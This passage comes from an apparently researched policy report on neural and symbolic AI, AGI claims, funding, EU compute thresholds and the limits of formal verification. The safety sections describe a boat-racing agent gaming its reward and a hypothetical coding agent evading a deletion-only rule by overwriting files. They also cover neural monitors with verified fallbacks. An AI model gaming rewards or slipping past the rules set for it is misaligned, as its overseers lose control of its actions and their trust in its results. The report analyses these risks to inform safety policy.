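The AGI Society, which has a conference and a journal on the subject, responded within days. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) observes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that researchers have no generally accepted test either. It therefore compares Astra with many proposed tests, including Alan Turing's imitation game and Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

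Astra's results are uneven. It solved nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems, but OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Nobody had directly tested it on several other abilities that researchers have proposed as part of general intelligence.

AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with another's work. An unreleased model produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. The distinction matters for the convergence claim because a company with many impressive systems hasn't necessarily built one general system.

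If Huang and Brockman are right, the convergence claim holds only in its loosest form. As far as OpenAI has disclosed, Astra is a large neural network that can use tools, and it reached 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 games without a code interpreter. AGI would have arrived without anyone building logic into a network, and the 61.8% of AAAI survey respondents who wanted a symbolic share of at least half would have been wrong by almost any measure of that share.

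### How earlier predictions turned out

Predictions of human-level AI have a poor record, including those made by advocates of symbolic AI. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who had helped write one of the first programs that could prove theorems, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. The Effective Altruism Forum post cites the failure of many such predictions as a reason to doubt Hassabis. These failures are a good reason to be less confident in current forecasts, but they can't show that those forecasts are wrong, because predictions of earlier dates will have failed whenever AGI arrives.

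The 2024 paper by Maykish and colleagues forecast leaps within 12 to 18 months, which was too vague to be proved wrong. It picked out step-by-step reasoning, agents and program-writing, which all turned out to be important, but it also picked out 15 other techniques and functions, so it was likely to be right about some. The dates it quoted from other people are easier to judge. Sam Altman had said that AGI could arrive as soon as 2025, and that year ended without a system widely accepted as AGI. Dario Amodei had suggested 2026 or 2027, which is still possible.

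The *AI 2027* scenario is a better model of how to make a prediction, because it included numbers that could be checked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that by early 2026 progress on the measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. The scenario has AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, that period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

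By November the same group, Lifland and colleagues, had calculated from METR's estimate that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Both findings can be true, since benchmark scores and the speed of research are different measures. But METR's range is wide, and at its low end the five-month lead could well disappear.

Sceptics' predictions are harder to check because they seldom include dates. The 76% in the AAAI survey who predicted that scaling would fail did not say by when. When sceptics have named a specific ability that neural networks lack, such as solving the ARC puzzles, they have often been proved wrong within a year or two. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

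People have tended to expect AGI too early and, more recently, individual abilities too late. We would see this pattern if benchmarks left out something AGI needs, such as learning on the job, but also if people raised the standard for AGI each time a system met the old one.

A fixed list of tasks with a deadline can help to separate these explanations. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, agreed on ten very different tasks and a deadline of the end of 2027. According to AGI Society, they said completing at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, and Marcus cited the list in his reply to Huang. One task is to turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a program can verify, which Axiom Math's agents have already done for a standard reference work. No program can verify success on some of the other tasks, such as writing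 a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.

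## What the claim implies for research funding, regulation and safety

Governments must decide whether to fund one approach to AI or several, which systems to regulate, and what evidence of safety to accept, while forecasters still disagree about when general AI will arrive. The convergence claim is relevant to each of these decisions.

### Spreading the money or following what scales

In "Charting Multiple Courses to Artificial General Intelligence" (2025), the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, argues against relying on ever-larger language models. The American Enterprise Institute summarises RAND's reasons in "A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI" (2025). Language models give wrong answers confidently, and they memorise answers, so they falter when a simple problem is reworded. Good training text is finite, and energy costs are becoming prohibitive. RAND therefore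 recommends that the United States, in its race with China, pursue other approaches as well, such as neural networks with physics built in and computing modelled on the brain.

The complaint about memorisation is less convincing now that general-purpose models solve most ARC puzzles, a set designed to defeat memorisation. The limits on text and energy are harder to dismiss. Training models on their own attempts, as scored by checkers, eases the limit on text but uses a lot of computing power.

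The Computing Community Consortium, which represents American academic computer scientists, makes a more historical argument in *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025). AI has had several dominant approaches, each of which looked final until another replaced it. The federal government funded the successors long before anyone knew which would become dominant. The paper describes six candidates for the next dominant approach, including neurosymbolic AI and embodied AI (systems with a physical presence, such as robots).

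They chose approaches that were possible, "but not necessarily likely", so a funder can't use their list to decide how much to give each one. They also concede that researchers haven't found a universal way to join neural and symbolic methods. Academics have an obvious interest in more public research money, although that doesn't make their history wrong.

In *American AI Leadership Should Not Be Defined By Machine Learning*, the defence analyst Carchidi argues that the US government should make neurosymbolic AI a priority and create a national research institute for it. The history he recounts supports funding a range of approaches more than it supports favouring neurosymbolic AI. The National Science Foundation funded Geoffrey Hinton's work on neural networks in the 1980s, when symbolic AI was dominant. In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research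 agency, started a large programme whose aims included a general-purpose expert system built on symbolic AI. DARPA expected progress in each area to help the others, an idea similar to the convergence claim. The programme had ended by 1993, with useful results in vision and speech but no general system.

The argument for backing methods that scale is that their gains are unusually predictable. Jensen and colleagues quote OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, raising spending from $1 billion to $10 billion brings the same improvement as raising it from $10 billion to $100 billion. Nobody has a comparable formula for neurosymbolic AI. Transformer also finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and general-purpose models have already overtaken many specialised hybrids.

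But Altman's formula is also a reason for governments to spend their money elsewhere. According to Carchidi, private investment in American AI came to $67.2 billion in 2023, while federal agencies allocated $1.8 billion to AI research. Adding $100 million of government money to the private total would buy less than a thousandth of the improvement that a tenfold increase would bring. Adding the same sum to a $50 million research programme would triple its budget and, if the same formula applied, buy almost half of that improvement.

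The argument for funding neglected alternatives to scaling is weak where it assumes that more money would improve them. An approach may be neglected because it doesn't work, in which case tripling its budget would achieve very little. Supporters of scaling and supporters of alternatives therefore disagree mainly about how much the alternatives would improve with more funding, and moderately larger experiments could settle that.

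If AGI needs only loose integration, such as language models that run code, companies are already funding that work. Public money would make more difference if spent on tight integration, which companies have mostly not pursued, and on removal tests of leading models, whose results companies have little reason to publish.

### What is funded now

DARPA's main programme in this area, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), tries to build hybrid systems that military operators can trust. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025), also by Carchidi, gives ANSR's budget as $9.62 million, $14 million and $19 million for the fiscal years 2023 to 2025, and the request for 2026 as $4 million. The research institute SRI, one of the contractors, lists its share as $5.4 million in *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*.

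DARPA's *CLARA* describes a newer programme that opened in February 2026. It aims to integrate learning and automated reasoning tightly, because DARPA thinks the industry's habit of tacking reasoning components onto language models gives weak assurance. DARPA (2026) limits each award to a total of $2 million over two years.

| Programme or company | Approach | Money |
|---|---|---|
| ANSR | Neurosymbolic | $46.6 million over four fiscal years, including the 2026 request |
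| CLARA | Tight integration | Up to $2 million per award |
| Unreasonable Labs | Neurosymbolic | $13.5 million |
| World Labs | World models | $1 billion |
| Advanced Machine Intelligence | World models | Over $1 billion |
| Odyssey | World models | $310 million |
| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver's company) | Reinforcement learning | Over $1 billion |

The company figures all come from Transformer, and each covers a single funding round. The four companies at the bottom of the table together raised more than fifty times as much as ANSR and Unreasonable Labs combined. The table leaves out companies such as Harmonic and Axiom Math, which pair language models with proof checkers. Counting them as neurosymbolic would narrow the gap.

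Far more money has gone into scaling. Marcus estimated in Fortune (2025) that investors had spent about half a trillion dollars on the premise that more data and processors would produce AGI, though some of this money paid for data centres that could run other kinds of AI. Forecast International reports that in mid-2025 the US military also awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Any one of these contracts could be worth more than four times ANSR's entire budget, although the sums aren't strictly comparable because the contracts pay for prototypes and ANSR pays for research.

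The big AI companies are also looking for alternatives themselves. According to Transformer, OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer to study new designs. Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The companies' own search weakens the argument that nobody will explore alternatives unless governments pay for it.

### Whether China backs several routes

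Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* that China is pursuing several approaches to general AI while Western companies concentrate on language models. Their brief, from a research centre at Georgetown University, draws on statements by Chinese officials and scientists. In May 2023 Beijing's city government published a plan with four items on large models and one on "new paths" to general AI, including robots and brain-inspired systems. In March 2024 a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences called for developing general AI "in multiple ways". Beijing's Haidian district, home to about 1,300 AI companies, followed in April with a three-year plan for embodied AI.

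Some of the scientists seem to hold views close to the convergence claim. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University wants to combine large generative models with knowledge graphs (stores of facts about how things are related) and the first principles of the physical world. Zhu Songchun founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence on the premise that large language models are a dead end. He compares China's work on them to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon.

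This is good evidence that influential people in China want to pursue several routes to general AI, but weaker evidence that China funds them on a large scale, because plans and speeches don't show how much is spent. Hannas and colleagues also searched for Chinese papers on general AI and language models. They reviewed 63 and picked out 24 that address obstacles to generality. At least a few of these, such as a survey of how language models learn from examples in a prompt, are about improving language models rather than replacing them.

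Their warning that Western developers would have little to fall back on also looks less convincing now that investors have put over $3 billion into world models and reinforcement learning. As far as these sources show, neither country has made the full combination of generative, multimodal and neurosymbolic AI a funding priority.

### Rules that count computation

Regulators need some way to identify the most capable models before they cause harm. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). Such a model is classified as posing a systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties.

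A common rule of thumb lets developers estimate the figure before they start:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25, which is over it. The main advantage of counting computation is that a developer can estimate it before the model exists, when nobody can yet measure what the model can do.

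*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission can enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. The July amendments to the Act, known as the Omnibus, did not delay the duties for these models, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

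The threshold dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany wanted to raise it to spare their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supported revising it and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but it hadn't committed to doing so by April 2026. At that point Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to cross it within months. The Commission seems not to have changed the threshold since.

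That debate is mostly about rules that catch too many models, but the convergence claim raises the worry that they could catch too few. If built-in logic lets a system learn from less data, it could match a leading model and stay below the threshold. Jiayuan Mao's neurosymbolic system, for example, needed only a tenth of the training examples to answer questions about scenes as accurately as a neural network. If a general model that now takes 5 × 10^25 operations could make the same saving, it would take 5 × 10^24, half the threshold. Nobody has shown such a saving in a general system, but if one were possible, raising the threshold would let more of these models escape the rules, and a right of rebuttal wouldn't prevent that.

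Capability that comes from a harness is a more immediate problem, because it already exists. Better memory management in the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games by 37 points without any extra training. Regulators would watch Astra anyway because it is a frontier model, but another company could build tools around a smaller, unmonitored model or combine several models that are each below the threshold.

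Defenders of the EU AI Act can reply that computation only creates a presumption. Article 51 also covers a model that shows high-impact capabilities in technical tests. The Commission can also classify a model itself, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* describes the panel as 60 independent experts who will evaluate risks and help set testing standards. The Omnibus also gave the EU's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising certain systems built on general-purpose models, which include some harnesses.

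These powers cover a good part of the gap, but someone has to suspect an inconspicuous model before testing it, and the test has to include the tools that users will have. An evaluator who tried Astra only in the harness with poor memory would have badly underestimated it. Developers can also release a better harness months after the evaluation.

Other parts of the Act apply to uses such as recruitment, credit assessment and medical devices, regardless of computation, so they would cover a neurosymbolic system as readily as a purely neural one. But the Omnibus postponed these rules. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and toys.

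### What a proof can make safe

Advocates often say that symbolic parts would make AI safer because people can verify them. In a presentation for its newer programme, DARPA (2026) says that automated reasoning offers high assurance and strong explanations, while machine learning is error-prone and offers weak assurance. A proof can rule out a failure in every possible case, which no test suite can do.

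The guarantee depends on its assumptions, though. Suppose a hospital system uses a neural network to read a patient's weight from a scanned form, and a symbolic program to recommend a dose. Engineers prove that the program never exceeds the maximum dose for the weight it receives. Then:

chance of an overdose ≤ chance of misreading the form + chance of an error in the dosing rule

If the network misreads one form in 1,000, about 50 of every 50,000 patients will get a dose based on the wrong weight, even though the proof remains valid in all 50 cases. The proof is still useful because it lets engineers concentrate on the forms and the dosing rule, but it does not establish whether a patient needed the drug.

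The neural part also chooses what to submit. If Claude Code's rules for shell commands forbid only deletion, for example, the agent can still overwrite a file with blank text. A more careful rule would stop that too, but if the people writing the rules miss even one route, the agent could find it.

DARPA considers add-on reasoning "an importantly limited way" of providing safeguards, but that is too sweeping for mathematics, where a separate checker gives excellent assurance because it checks the complete proof. The hospital's program receives only a number from the network. The assurance therefore depends on how much of the problem the symbolic part has access to. Tight integration doesn't solve this by itself, because networks trained under logical rules can still break them later or satisfy them through reasoning shortcuts.

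More general systems are harder to verify because a proof is likely to cover a smaller share of their behaviour. The same DARPA presentation lists narrow applicability as a weakness of automated reasoning and adds that such reasoning becomes less tractable as its language becomes more expressive. Engineers can specify a maximum dose, but nobody has a formal specification of giving honest advice or not manipulating a lonely user, and an AGI would do thousands of things like these.

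A partial remedy is to add a monitor around the neural part that switches to a simple, verified fallback when something looks wrong. DARPA's *ANSR* says this keeps operations safe but that frequent fallbacks compromise the mission. For example, a drone that flies home whenever it sees something unfamiliar is nearly useless. DARPA hopes a hybrid would need its fallback less often because it can use background knowledge.

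### Values learned from human text

Adam Marblestone, the former DeepMind scientist, told Transformer that AI systems closer to the brain might be "pretty dangerous", and that we may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising language models first. He argues that a model trained on a vast sample of human writing picks up something like ordinary human values, which leaves it fairly close to something developers can adjust to be honest, helpful and harmless.

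A system that learns only from its own experience has no such starting point. It learns to pursue whatever its reward measures. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents rewarded for points in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. A similar failure in an agent running a power grid could cause serious harm.

Marblestone's argument is plausible, but nobody seems to have properly made the comparison it rests on. The boat agents were far less capable than a language model, and human writing contains plenty of cruelty and deceit as well as decency. A fair test would train both kinds of system to the same level of skill, give them a task with an exploitable reward, and see which exploits it.

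Marblestone's argument also gets weaker as developers change how they train language models. Reinforcement learning with checkers, the method that has done most to bring symbolic programs into the training of leading models, rewards a model for passing a test, much as the game rewarded the boats for points. The model still starts from human text, but each round of this training could move it further from that starting point and so erode the advantage he describes.

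A proof covers the few requirements that people can state exactly, while inherited values might help with the many others. A hybrid built on a language model could have both, but one that learned everything from rules and its own experience would have only proofs. That is a good reason to ask how a "neurosymbolic" system was trained before accepting that it is safer.

### Signs that should change a plan

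Some preparations make sense whichever technical approach succeeds. In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient and countering AI-enabled military threats, whatever course AGI takes. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that members of Congress and security experts discussed similar "no-regrets" actions at a meeting, along with warning signs of more general and autonomous AI.

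Other plans depend on the four premises, and should change if the evidence does. These signs follow from what each premise predicts:

| Premise | Sign to watch for | Change of plan |
|---|---|---|
| Complementarity | A neural substitute does a solver's job equally well at about the same cost | Fund symbolic tools to certify results, not to add ability |
| Necessity | A system passes an agreed test of AGI without a symbolic part that advocates had named in advance as essential | Stop counting on a missing symbolic method to delay AGI |
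| Feasibility | A large network with built-in logic matches a plain one on broad tests and keeps its rules on unfamiliar inputs | Fund bigger versions, and lower computation thresholds if it needs less training |
| Momentum | The gap between models' scores with and without their tools widens with each generation | Test and regulate whole systems, not just models |

If ten times more training brought no improvement on tasks without a checker, while hybrids kept improving on them, the case that hybrids are necessary would be much stronger and public money should go to them. If well-funded attempts fail to produce a large network with built-in logic, funders should favour loose integration.

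Most of these signs can only be checked with measurements that companies don't regularly publish. Governments could ask for them as a condition of large contracts, starting with each model's scores with and without its tools. The request is reasonable, since ARC Prize already publishes results for the same model in different harnesses.

Funding rounds are easier to observe but are a poor guide to momentum, because companies can relabel themselves faster than they can change their technology. Alexandre LeBrun, who runs Advanced Machine Intelligence, predicted in March 2026 that within six months "every company will call itself a world model to raise funding".
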